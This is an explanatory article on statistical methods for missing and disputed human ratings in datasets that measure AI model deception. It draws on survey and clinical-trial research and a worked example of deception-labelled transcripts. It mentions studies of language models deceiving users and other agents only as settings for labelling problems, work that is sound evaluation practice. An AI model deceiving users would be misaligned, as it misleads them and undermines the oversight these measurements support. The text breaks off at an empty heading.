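# Handling Missing and Disputed Human Ratings in Datasets of Model Behaviour

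## Missing ratings, disputed ratings and how they bias a result

Researchers often study how an AI system behaves by asking people to judge what it did. Each thing they judge is an item, which can be one answer from a chatbot, one transcript (the written record of a model's exchange with a user, or of its work on a task), or a pair of answers from which the person picks the better. A rating is one person's judgement of one item. A dataset usually needs a single value for each item, such as "deceptive" or "not deceptive", which is called the label.

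The simplest use of labels is counting. To report how often a model deceives its users, someone has to decide whether each item is deceptive. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many teams have an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people, rate most of the items, and use human labels to check the judge. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software engineering, takes its deception rates from an AI judge. To support their choice of judge, its researchers compared candidates with human labels on 100 responses.

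Labels also serve as a reference standard when someone tests a detector, meaning that they are treated as the best available judgement of the truth. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag deceptive responses and reported an F1 score of 0.916 against human annotators. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of deceptive responses that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are right.) Errors in the labels make such a score less reliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that an automatic rater flagged many transcripts as deceptive that MASK, an honesty benchmark, had labelled honest. Either the rater or MASK could be wrong, and a detector that agrees with one will score poorly against the other.

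Developers also train models on ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes a model towards the kind of output that raters preferred, so any bias in the ratings can end up in the model's behaviour.

### Four ways to lack a clear label

Medicine has dealt with incomplete test results for much longer than AI research has, and its terms apply well to human ratings. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, distinguish between missing results, where nobody recorded anything, uninterpretable results, where someone performed the test but the result is invalid (a blurred scan, for instance), and intermediate results, which are valid but lie between clearly positive and clearly negative.

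From here on, a "missing rating" means that an item should have a usable human rating but has none. Some items never get a rating, because the money ran out or the rater closed the window. Others get an unusable one, because the rater saw only half the transcript or clicked through fifty transcripts in two minutes. The two cases are still worth distinguishing, since a batch of unusable ratings may point to a broken interface or a careless rater, and a second attempt may well succeed.

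"Cannot tell" is different because it is an answer. The rater read the transcript properly and found that the evidence did not settle the question. The rating may also carry information about the truth. Diagnostic researchers reserve the word "indeterminate" for a result that is equally common among people with and without the condition, and so does not change the probability of the condition. "Cannot tell" may not meet that definition. If raters give it more often to deceptive transcripts than to honest ones, it is weak evidence of deception. Asad and colleagues let annotators mark items "Unclear" and excluded those items from the comparison with their detector. This is a common choice, but Stahlmann and colleagues warn that removing the in-between cases from a test population leaves only the clear ones, and a test can look more accurate on those than it will in use.

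Other items are disputed, meaning that several people gave usable ratings but the ratings conflict, whether through a rater's error, an ambiguous item or differing values. The rate of disagreement varies widely between studies. *DECOR* (2026), a study of deception by language models, had two experts independently judge both the reasoning and the response in 600 scenarios, and they disagreed on 86 of the 1,200 judgements (7.2%). *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, had 247 paid annotators rate 300 transcripts, but only 53 of the transcripts went to two people. The two annotators gave conflicting answers to 158 of the 595 questions on these transcripts (26.6%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.27 on one part of the questionnaire and 0.14 on the other. The remaining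 transcripts had one rating each, so any disagreements that a second annotator would have revealed are missing from the data.

Disputes also cluster by subject. In *DECOR*, the experts agreed on 96.7% of the responses about the economy but only 78.3% of those about education. Each domain has 120 responses, so education accounts for 26 of the 86 disagreements. Dropping the disputed items would therefore remove a disproportionate number of education responses.

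### The running example

Suppose a developer sends each of 1,000 transcripts, 600 short and 400 long, to three raters and asks them whether the model deceived the user. Of these transcripts, 200 come back with no ratings. The other 800 come back with three clear answers each, and no rater answers "cannot tell".

| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to raters | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Came back unrated | 40 | 160 | 200 |
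| Rated | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| "Yes" by majority | 56 | 69 | 125 |
| "No" by majority | 504 | 171 | 675 |

The raters were unanimous on 650 of the 1,000 transcripts and disagreed on 150. The other 200 had no ratings. The estimated share of transcripts that show deception depends on how the developer handles the 350 disputed and unrated ones.

| Ratings | Transcripts | "Yes" if every open item counts as "no" | "Yes" if every open item counts as "yes" |
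|---|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| One "yes", two "no" | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Three "no" | 585 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 415 (41.5%) |

So the same ratings support any rate from 6.5% to 41.5%. A developer who wants proof beyond doubt before calling a model deceptive would lean towards the low figure, and one who treats any suspicion as a warning would lean towards the high one. The range is, if anything, too narrow, because both ends depend on the 650 unanimous verdicts being correct, and three raters can all miss the same lie.

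### The bias of the observed mean

Most people faced with unrated items simply average the rated ones. There is an exact expression for how far off that average is.

Write Y = 1 for an item that really shows the behaviour and Y = 0 for one that does not. Write R = 1 for an item that gets a rating and R = 0 for one that does not. Every item has a Y, but the analyst sees it only where R = 1. (Assume for the moment that raters are right whenever they answer.) With E standing for the average over all items, rated or not, the average over the rated items is E[RY]/E[R]. Subtract the true average, E[Y], and put everything over the same denominator:

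E[RY]/E[R] − E[Y] = (E[RY] − E[R]·E[Y]) / E[R] = Cov(R,Y) / E[R]

The covariance, Cov(R,Y), is positive if items with the behaviour are more likely to get a rating than items without it, negative if they are less likely, and zero if there is no difference. The denominator is the overall share of items with a rating. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that the formula is just algebra, so it holds for any dataset, however the gaps arose, provided the recorded values are trustworthy. Survey statisticians have used a similar formula since Bethlehem's work in 1988. *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, by Flygare and Hedlin, gives this version, which replaces R with each person's probability of responding and holds approximately.

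Suppose the behaviour occurs in 20% of items, and raters return ratings for 60% of those items but 90% of the rest, perhaps because transcripts that show the behaviour are tiring to read. The share of all items with a rating is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. The share that have a rating and show the behaviour is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The observed rate is therefore 0.12/0.84, or 14.3%. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.12 − 0.84 × 0.2 = −0.048, and dividing by 0.84 gives −0.057. Even with 84% of items rated, the observed rate is more than a quarter below the true rate.

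For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is the share of items with the behaviour, times the share without, times the difference between their response probabilities, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.048. If the two response probabilities are equal, the bias is zero, even if both are 10%, so the response rate alone is a poor guide to bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 survey studies in which the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias were only weakly related. Flygare and Hedlin sent questionnaires to a sample of residents of Solna, in Sweden, whose incomes they already knew from the tax authority. About 41% replied, and they earned 383,000 kronor on average, against 352,000 for the whole sample. In their survey of a university department only 28% replied, but respondents and nonrespondents had almost the same average salary.

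Collecting more ratings does not help either. If the developer in the 20% example rated ten times as many transcripts by the same process, the observed rate would settle more closely around 14.3%. Meng calculated how large this problem can be using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between taking part in the survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was only about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. In the 20% example, the corresponding correlation is about −0.33.

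The formula also applies to disputed ratings. If a researcher discards disputed items, R marks the items that keep a label, and the bias depends on whether raters are more likely to disagree about items with the behaviour than about items without it. This is very likely for something like subtle deception.

### Three kinds of missingness

Whether the covariance is zero, and whether an analyst can do anything about it if not, depends on why the ratings are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may safely ignore the process behind the gaps, and statisticians now sort such processes into three kinds on the strength of that paper. (One of the three names came from elsewhere. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin did not mention "missing completely at random" in 1976 and wrote instead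 of data "observed at random".)

Ratings are missing completely at random when the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on the item or its true rating. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. Similarly, a storage fault might delete one rating in ten, whatever the transcripts contain. The remaining ratings would be a random sample of the full set, so their average would be less precise but not biased.

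Ratings are missing at random when, given the recorded features of the item and rater, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on the rating itself. Van Buuren's weighing scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the surface is recorded. Similarly, suppose raters have twenty minutes per transcript and often run out of time on long ones. If deceptive and honest transcripts of the same length are equally likely to get a rating, the ratings are missing at random. In symbols, with X for the recorded features, P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Analysts who rely on this usually also assume that every kind of item has some chance of being rated, as Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) do in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. If transcripts over a certain length were never rated, analysts would have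 no ratings of similar transcripts from which to estimate the missing ones.

A plain average of the rated items can still be badly off, although the name suggests that the missing ratings are harmless. In the running example, raters returned ratings for 93% of the short transcripts but only 60% of the long ones. Their majority votes found deception more often in the long ones, so the rated set underrepresents the transcripts where deception seems to be common. To show the effect on real ratings, Zeng and colleagues took a public collection of nearly 82,000 chat messages with human scores for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity, and hid some of the scores based only on recorded features. The averages of the remaining scores missed the true averages, and their confidence intervals did not contain the true values.

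Ratings are missing not at random when their absence depends on what they would have been, even after accounting for recorded features. For example, a rater who suspects a lie but cannot identify it may skip the transcript for an easier one, which would leave deceptive transcripts unrated more often than honest ones of the same length. Surveys have a similar problem because people who do volunteer work answer them more readily than people who do not. The National Research Council notes that this difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments for traits such as age and sex cannot remove it. In feedback collected through chatbot buttons, bad ratings are probably overrepresented. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that few users click and that dissatisfied users click more often, which would make a system look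 worse than it is.

Which kind of missingness applies depends partly on what the dataset records. If nobody had recorded transcript length, the time-outs above would count as missing not at random, because length is correlated with deception and the analyst could not adjust for it. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, accordingly define missing at random only relative to a stated set of variables. They also show that adjusting for every available feature, as many textbooks roughly advise, can introduce bias. This can happen when a feature shares one hidden cause with the gaps and a different hidden cause with the rating. Comparing items that are alike in that feature then creates a dependence between the two causes, and so between the gaps and the rating. In their study of how sexual identity changed over time in a Stockholm health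 survey, they concluded that income should be left out.

### Why the ratings alone cannot settle which kind it is

An analyst can often rule out missing completely at random by comparing response rates. Rates of 93% for short transcripts and 60% for long ones would be very unlikely if every rating had the same chance of going missing. No such check can distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, and the 20% example shows why.

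Imagine 1,000 items that are alike in every recorded feature, of which 200 show the behaviour and 800 don't. Raters see 120 of the 200 and 720 of the 800, so the dataset contains 120 "yes", 720 "no" and 160 blanks, and 80 of the blanks are items with the behaviour. In a second set of 1,000 items, only 14.3% show the behaviour and every item has the same 84% chance of being rated. This dataset will also contain about 120 "yes", 720 "no" and 160 blanks, but only about 23 of the blanks will be items with the behaviour. Ratings are missing not at random in the first dataset and missing at random in the second. No statistical test can tell the two apart, because it can use only the counts, which are the same.

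Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. Any fitted model in which ratings are missing not at random can be split into two parts. One describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and the other describes the unseen values given the observed ones. Replacing the second part with the version that missing at random would require changes the predictions for the missing ratings but not the fit to the observed data, because that fit depends only on the first part. Researchers have published tests of one assumption against the other, but those tests are valid only if the particular model behind them is right, which nobody can check.

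Mathur and colleagues note that, as long as every sort of item has some chance of a complete record, at most one missing-at-random account fits any given set of observed data, and under mild conditions one always exists. Methods that assume ratings are missing at random, and add no restriction that conflicts with that account, therefore converge on the same answer as the data grow, whether or not the assumption is true. If two analysts use different methods of this kind and get the same rate, their agreement helps confirm their calculations but provides no information about the missing ratings.

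Morandi and Viswanathan met the same problem in practice. They simulated sparse, lopsided user feedback on a public dataset in which scores from the language model GPT-4 stood in for the truth. The raw average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical models did little better, missing by 22 to 33 points, until they added rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied users click and how much more readily dissatisfied ones do. The error then fell to between 4 and 13 points. They say that an operator can estimate both quantities from the feedback itself, which seems too hopeful, because a large number of thumbs-down may come from many unhappy users or from a few who click a lot. The missing knowledge has to come from outside the ratings. Stahlmann and colleagues reach the same view about medical tests, where the reasons for missing data lie in how people planned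 and ran the study and in who took part. For transcripts, that means finding out who had the 200 that came back without ratings, how long they were open, and why the rater gave up.

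## Deciding what to measure and recording why ratings are absent

An analyst can learn why ratings are missing only if someone records the reasons during collection, and which ratings count as missing depends on what the study is meant to measure. For drug trials, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) sets out a procedure for deciding what to measure. It was published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. Before designing a trial, its planners should define an "estimand", a precise description of the quantity they want to estimate. The estimand specifies the patients, the treatments being compared, the variable measured for each patient, and the summary that turns individual results into one number.

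A developer studying deception needs much the same list. In the running example, the summary is a percentage, and the population might be the 1,000 transcripts or all the conversations they came from. The variable is harder to define because the developer must also decide whose judgement counts. Ordinary raters can show how often ordinary users would feel deceived, and a split vote is then part of the finding. A specialist who has checked the evidence is a better judge of how often the model stated something it had evidence against, and for that purpose even the 800 rated transcripts may lack the rating needed. The same absent value can be missing data for one estimand and irrelevant to another, as the FDA, the US drug regulator, notes in its edition of the guideline.

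The guideline also separates missing data from events that change what there is to measure. Data are missing when a patient leaves the study, but when a patient only stops taking the drug, the investigators must decide how that bears on their question. A patient who dies has no later blood pressure to record, and the FDA advises against treating such values as missing. Similarly, a transcript that breaks off before the model replies contains no reply to judge, so more raters would not help. The developer has to decide beforehand whether to include such transcripts in the total.

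### "Deceptive" and "deceptive or never rated"

Suppose the developer reports the share of transcripts that "showed deception or were never rated". Of the 1,000 transcripts, 125 showed deception by majority vote and 200 had no ratings, so the share is 32.5%. Calculating it requires no assumption about how raters would have judged the 200 unrated transcripts. The share that showed deception alone does depend on those judgements, and could be anything from 12.5% to 32.5%.

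The combined figure of 325 is useful for planning if every transcript that nobody has cleared needs a second look before release. But it is a poor measure of the model because it also depends on the raters' working conditions. If they had forty minutes per transcript instead of twenty, the figure would probably fall even though the model had not changed. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data in randomized controlled trials*, raise the same objection to counting trial participants as "either smoking or missing". The health benefit comes from quitting, whether or not the person reports it.

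Sometimes the absence of a rating belongs in the definition of the outcome. The FDA gives the example of a patient who stops treatment because it is toxic, which investigators may reasonably count as a treatment failure. A study of harmful content could likewise define its outcome as "harmful, or too distressing for a rater to finish". This works only if the developer can distinguish transcripts that distressed the rater from those that timed out.

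### Reason codes

The FDA recommends planning to collect the reasons for missing data, and a rating platform can do this with a short list of codes. The following table shows the kind of missingness each code makes plausible and what would cast doubt on that interpretation.

| Code | Plausible reading | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Not assigned | Missing completely at random, if chance decided which items went out | Someone chose the items after reading them |
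| Timed out | Missing at random, given length | Deceptive transcripts take longer to judge than honest ones of the same length |
| Too long to judge | Missing at random, given length | Raters give up sooner when something looks wrong, or no transcript above a certain length has a rating |
| Skipped as distressing | Missing not at random, if the rating is about harm | The topic accounts for the skips, or the rating is about something unrelated, such as grammar |
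| Removed in quality control | Missing completely at random, if raters got items by chance and the check ignores their answers to those items | The check removes raters who often disagree with the others |
| Cannot tell | An answer, so not missing | The analysis accepts only "yes" or "no", which turns the answer into a gap that probably depends on the truth |

Teams can easily overlook quality control as a cause of missing ratings because they create these gaps themselves. Removing a rater who finished fifty transcripts in two minutes is fairly safe, but removing one for saying "yes" when two colleagues said "no" means that whether a rating is missing depends on what it was. If that rater was the only one to notice a subtle lie, the dataset loses its only correct rating of that transcript.

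The developer should record a reason code for each missing rating rather than one for each item. In the running example, each of the 200 unrated transcripts went to three raters, so there should be 600 codes. Three time-outs on a long transcript suggest that raters need more time, while one time-out and two skips for distress suggest that the content is part of the reason. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording reasons in trials for the same purpose. A participant who left because they moved house may well resemble those who stayed, so it is believable that their data are missing at random.

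The platform can log time-outs, assignments and removals automatically, but only the rater knows why they skipped an item. Some raters will pick whichever reason code is quickest to click, and others will close the window without picking one. Researchers can partly check whether people who give reasons resemble those who don't. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* describes an experiment in a 2017 survey of US federal employees, in which some people could opt out but first had to give their main reason. Existing employee records suggested that those who opted out were broadly representative of all who did not respond. A developer could similarly compare missing ratings that have a reason code with those that don't, using the items' length, topic and language. Raters who compare two answers also need a way to say that both are reasonable, since that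 is a judgement about the pair, not a missing rating.

### Random assignment

If raters choose their own transcripts, they rate the easy ones first and may never rate the difficult ones. It also becomes hard to tell whether a rater is strict or chose transcripts with more deception. Suppose one rater answers "yes" on 30% of transcripts and another on 10%. If the transcripts were assigned at random, a gap much larger than chance would produce must come from the raters. If the raters chose their own, the transcripts could also explain the gap.

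According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of survey research, Mahalanobis developed a method in 1946 that gives each interviewer a random part of the sample, so the analyst can estimate how much of the error comes from interviewers. When there are few interviewers, that error can exceed the error from all other sources. Randomly assigning transcripts to raters also lets a developer compare skip rates. A rater who skips far more than colleagues with similar transcripts may need a break, clearer instructions or different work, and the skipped transcripts can go to someone else.

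### Following up a random part of the gaps

Random assignment still leaves some transcripts unrated, and getting ratings for all of them may cost too much. Hansen and Hurwitz addressed this cost problem for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004). They proposed drawing a random sample of the people who did not reply and making a much greater effort to get answers from them. This second sample then represents everyone who did not reply.

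Let n₁ be the number of rated items, n₀ the number of unrated ones and n the total. Let ȳ₁ be the share of "yes" among the rated items and ȳ₂ the share in the follow-up sample. The estimate is

(n₁ȳ₁ + n₀ȳ₂) / n

Suppose the developer draws 50 of the 200 unrated transcripts at random, gives raters as long as they need, and gets a majority "yes" on 20 of the 50. Each sampled transcript represents four unrated ones, so the 20 count as 80. The estimate for all 1,000 transcripts is (800 × 0.15625 + 200 × 0.40)/1,000 = (125 + 80)/1,000, or 20.5%, compared with a plain average of 15.6% for the rated transcripts.

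The follow-up also provides evidence, which the original ratings could not, about whether ratings were missing at random given length. If they were, unrated transcripts would show deception as often as rated ones of the same length, which is 10% for short transcripts and 28.75% for long ones. A follow-up sample of 10 short and 40 long transcripts should then contain 12 or 13 deceptive ones. The chance of finding 20 or more would be around 2%, so a result that high would give the developer good reason to suspect that deception itself made transcripts less likely to be rated.

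There is a price in precision. If the 1,000 transcripts are a random sample from a much larger set, the squared standard error of the estimate is approximately

(n₁s₁² + n₀²s₂²/m) / n² + n₀n₁(ȳ₂ − ȳ₁)² / n³

where m is the size of the follow-up sample, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the ratings in the two groups (for a yes-or-no rating, the share of "yes" times the share of "no"). Here the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, against 1.3 for the plain average. But if the follow-up is accurate, the plain average is nearly five points too low, so the less precise estimate is clearly better.

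*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Herbert Smith, 2009) shows that following up non-respondents can either reduce error or increase it. A postal survey of nurses had a response rate of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then drew a sample of 1,300 nurses who had not replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In California, 6.0% of the original respondents were men, compared with 10.6% in the follow-up sample. Combining the samples cut the total error in that figure by about 70%. Nurses' ratings of their hospitals, however, were the same in both samples. There was no bias to correct in these ratings, so combining the samples only added noise, and the error was more than four times that of the original estimate. The researchers could not have known this without doing the follow-up.

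A response rate of 91% is unusually good. In the 2004 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, interviewers still had 2,171 open cases after about ten weeks. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes how they kept a random half, dropped the rest, and gave the answers from the kept half double weight. The weighted overall response rate was still only 70.4%. If raters in the running example rated only 40 of the 50 follow-up transcripts, the other 10 would represent 40 of the original 1,000. Apart from sampling error, the developer would then be uncertain about 4% of the transcripts instead of 20%.

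Extra effort can also produce worse ratings. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach et al., 2020) discusses the concern that people who answer only after much persuasion answer less accurately, so pursuing them could increase the total error. With transcripts, follow-up raters who have more time may instead notice lies that the first raters would have missed, making the unrated transcripts seem more deceptive than they are by the original standard. To check for this, the developer can mix in some already rated transcripts without telling the raters which they are.

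### Looking for patterns in the gaps

The overall response rate is a weak guide to bias, as the 59 studies cited by the National Research Council showed. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) compiled these studies and took 959 estimates from them. In each study, researchers could estimate the bias, for instance by matching a sample to administrative records or following up people who had not replied. Herbert Smith's survey of nurses helps to explain why the link is so weak. It had a single response rate, yet it was well off on the share of men and accurate on the quality of hospitals. Similarly, a set of transcripts with 80% rated could give a good estimate of how polite a model is and a bad one of how often it lies.

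Response rates still have some value. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the same data and found that some surveys had more bias across their estimates than others. They argue that raising the response rate can reduce bias on average, even if it does little for a given estimate. Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, points out that Brick and Tourangeau's results depended somewhat on how they combined each survey's estimates into one score.

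It is more useful to compare response rates across recorded features, such as length, topic, language, rater and date. In the running example, 560 short transcripts have ratings and 40 do not, so the odds of a rating are 14 to 1. For long transcripts the odds are 240 to 160, or 1.5 to 1. A logistic regression, which models the log odds of a rating from the recorded features, would give the ratio of these odds, about 9.3, if length were the only feature. Analysts can add other features, such as topic, to check whether length still matters among transcripts on the same topic. If long transcripts are mostly about software, an analyst who compares only by length could mistake an effect of topic for an effect of length.

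Little's test combines such comparisons into a single test of whether data are missing completely at random. It checks whether the averages of the observed variables differ between groups of items with different patterns of missing data. When only ratings are missing, it compares the recorded features of rated and unrated items. Long transcripts make up 30% of the rated set and 80% of the unrated set, so the test would firmly reject missing completely at random, but it would not show whether adjusting for length is enough. Data could also pass the test without being missing completely at random, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference, or the gaps may depend on deception but not on any recorded feature.

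### What contact attempts can reveal

Comparing early with late responders goes a little further because it uses the outcome itself. It relies on the assumption that people who answer only after several attempts resemble those who never answer. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism in an Internet based smoking cessation trial* (Jackson, Mason and colleagues, 2012) applied this comparison to iQuit, a trial of online advice for smokers. After six months, staff phoned each participant up to ten times to ask whether they had stopped smoking, then sent one email where possible. They still had no answer from 1,036 of the 1,758 participants (59%). Adding up the published counts by type of contact gives the following.

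| Contact that produced an answer | Answers | Had stopped smoking |
|---|---|---|
| First phone call | 214 | 50 (23.4%) |
| Second to tenth phone call | 425 | 75 (17.6%) |
| Email | 83 | 37 (44.6%) |
| All | 722 | 162 (22.4%) |

The researchers first tried to estimate directly how much quitting affected the chance of an answer, using a model that ignored the number of attempts. The estimate was almost useless because its 95% confidence interval ran from nearly all of the missing participants having quit to nearly none. This was to be expected, since the observed data alone cannot determine the effect.

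They then modelled each attempt separately. If quitters are easier to reach, their share among those who answer should fall from one attempt to the next, and the speed of the fall indicates how many quitters remain unreached. This method relies on the assumption that quitting changes the odds of an answer by the same factor at every attempt. In the fitted model, quitters appeared slightly easier to reach, but the data were also consistent with no difference. The estimated share of quitters among the missing was 17%, and it ranged from 14% to 19% when the researchers moved the key parameter two standard errors either way. When they instead assumed no link between quitting and answering, but adjusted for features such as age, the estimate was 18%. Age was the clearest predictor of a response, with older participants more likely to answer.

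The range of 14% to 19% is probably too narrow. People who replied to the email had quit more than twice as often as those who answered the phone. This suggests that quitting affected the chance of a response differently for email and phone, which the researchers acknowledge would break their assumption. The figures are still strong evidence against the common convention of counting every missing participant as a smoker. If staff had stopped after the first call, that convention would have counted 112 of the 162 known quitters as smokers.

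A rating platform can keep the same kind of history by logging every offer of a transcript to a rater, how long it stayed open and how it ended. If the first two offers have a twenty-minute limit and the third goes to a specialist with no limit, the third offer, like the email in iQuit, may produce ratings for a different sort of transcript. The developer should therefore analyse those ratings separately before using them as a guide to the transcripts nobody rated.

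## Leaving out missing and disputed items

Even after reminders and follow-up samples, some items will have no usable label when the analysis begins. The easiest treatment is complete-case analysis, which uses only the items that have a usable label. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, reviewed 158 articles of observational research from two leading political science journals. Of these, 80 stated or implied that the researchers had dropped incomplete records, while only 11 described a statistical model for filling the gaps. Some researchers may not notice that they are dropping records, because the standard regression functions in the statistical programming language R discard incomplete rows by default.

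The most obvious problem with leaving items out is lost data. In *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026), a survey study, only 22,609 of 41,934 observations were complete. Shrinking a sample this much makes standard errors about 36% larger. Rating forms with many questions have the same problem. If raters answer each of ten questions about a transcript 95% of the time, and the gaps are unrelated to each other, only about 60% of transcripts will have all ten answers. Bias is usually a greater worry, and whether dropping items causes it depends on what the analyst wants to estimate.

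### When complete-case analysis is safe

As the first section showed, dropping unrated items leaves an average unbiased only if an item's chance of being rated is unrelated to the rating it would get. In the running example, dropping the 200 unrated transcripts gives 125/800, or 15.6%. This is probably too low because most of the unrated transcripts are long.

Missing ratings can bias an average without biasing a regression. Suppose the developer wants to know how much more often long transcripts show deception than short ones, and only length affects the chance of a rating. The rated long transcripts are then a fair sample of all the long ones, and the rated short transcripts are a fair sample of all the short ones. The rates of 28.75% and 10% are unbiased, as is the gap between them, even though the overall average is too low. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased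 Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, explain that this holds for regression in general. A regression estimates the outcome separately at each value of the predictors, so some values can be underrepresented as long as the items at each value are typical and the model has the right form.

The same rule applies when the rating is a predictor. A developer might ask whether users are less likely to return after a deceptive conversation, using human ratings for deception and server logs for returns. Raters might skip deceptive transcripts because they are deceptive, which makes the ratings missing not at random. The comparison is still unbiased if, within both the deceptive and the honest conversations, users return equally often whether or not their transcripts were rated. Lin and Liu simulated this kind of problem by hiding a quarter of one predictor's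 values, with a probability that depended on the hidden value, and estimating the effect of a treatment whose true effect was 1. Over 500 repetitions, complete-case analysis was correct on average. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, averaged 1.057 because it wrongly assumed that the values were missing at random. When the gaps also depended on the treatment in combination with an unrecorded cause of the outcome, both methods failed.

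A further exception applies to logistic regression, which measures associations by odds ratios. These can be right even when the outcome itself affects the chance of a rating. Among the rated transcripts, the odds of deception are 69 to 171 for long ones and 56 to 504 for short ones, which gives an odds ratio of 3.63. If a deceptive transcript is only 80% as likely to get a rating as an honest one of the same length, the odds among the rated transcripts are 80% of the true odds in both groups, and the 80% cancels in the ratio. Under that assumption, about 134 of the 400 long transcripts and 73 of the 600 short ones would really be deceptive. The true overall rate would be 20.7%, five points above the complete-case figure, but the true odds ratio would still be 3.63. The exception doesn't extend to linear regression, because the true difference in percentages would be 21.3 points, while the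 rated transcripts give 18.75. Epidemiologists have long relied on this property in case-control studies, which select people according to whether they have the disease.

The following table summarises the rules. The column on averages follows from the bias formula in the first section, and the other rules come from Bartlett and colleagues and from *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*. The two regression columns refer to the coefficient of one predictor of interest, such as length.

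| What affects the chance of a complete record | Average | Linear regression | Odds ratio in logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Predictors only | Biased if they are related to the outcome | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Outcome only | Biased | Biased, unless the predictor has no effect | Unbiased |
| Outcome and the other predictors | Biased | Biased | Unbiased |
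| Outcome and the predictor of interest | Biased | Biased | Biased, unless their effects simply multiply |

The last row is the most worrying. If raters avoided deceptive transcripts only when the transcripts were long, perhaps because a lie is easy to identify in a short one, the true odds ratio would be 4.5, but the rated transcripts would still give 3.6.

*Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* shows that the exception can also fail when a yes-or-no label comes from a score. For example, raters might score their suspicion from 0 to 100 and give up more often on the most suspicious transcripts, while the developer counts every score above 50 as "yes". A transcript that would have scored 95 is then more likely to be missing than one that would have scored 55, although both are "yes". If long transcripts have more of the very high scores, a larger share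 of their "yes" labels is missing and the factors no longer cancel. In the study's calculations, the bias was very small when the score only weakly affected the chance that it was recorded, and grew as that effect strengthened and more data went missing.

Analysts can sometimes check which row of the table applies. Bartlett and colleagues studied whether flying hours predicted death among 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no recorded body mass index. Missingness was related to age, sex, route and flying hours, but after adjusting for these, they found no sign that it was related to death. Dropping the incomplete records was therefore reasonable. They could check this because they knew who had died. When the deception rating is the outcome, the developer can't make the same check, because the outcome is unknown for the unrated transcripts.

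### Dropping disputed items

Some developers also drop the items on which raters disagreed. In the running example, this means dropping all 350 disputed and unrated transcripts, which leaves 65 deceptive ones out of 650, or 10.0%. The fall from 15.6% comes entirely from dropping the 150 transcripts with split votes, which make up 48% of the transcripts with a "yes" majority but only 13% of those with a "no" majority.

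We would expect this pattern if raters miss lies more often than they mistake honest transcripts for deceptive ones. Suppose each rater, judging independently, flags 80% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones. All three will agree on a deceptive transcript 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³) and on an honest one 86% of the time (0.05³ + 0.95³). Unanimity would be equally common for both kinds only if raters were equally likely to err on both.

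Leaving out disputed items can remove much of a real dataset. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of coders found hate speech in 5%, but all of them agreed on it in only 1.3%. Keeping only unanimous verdicts would discard about three quarters of the tweets that most coders considered hateful. The paper also cites a dataset in which annotators judged whether reported events had really happened and agreed completely on just 2% of them. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021) found some disagreement on 85% of the online comments in its dataset, though this included disagreement over whether people would be comfortable seeing a comment on any platform.

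### Spectrum bias

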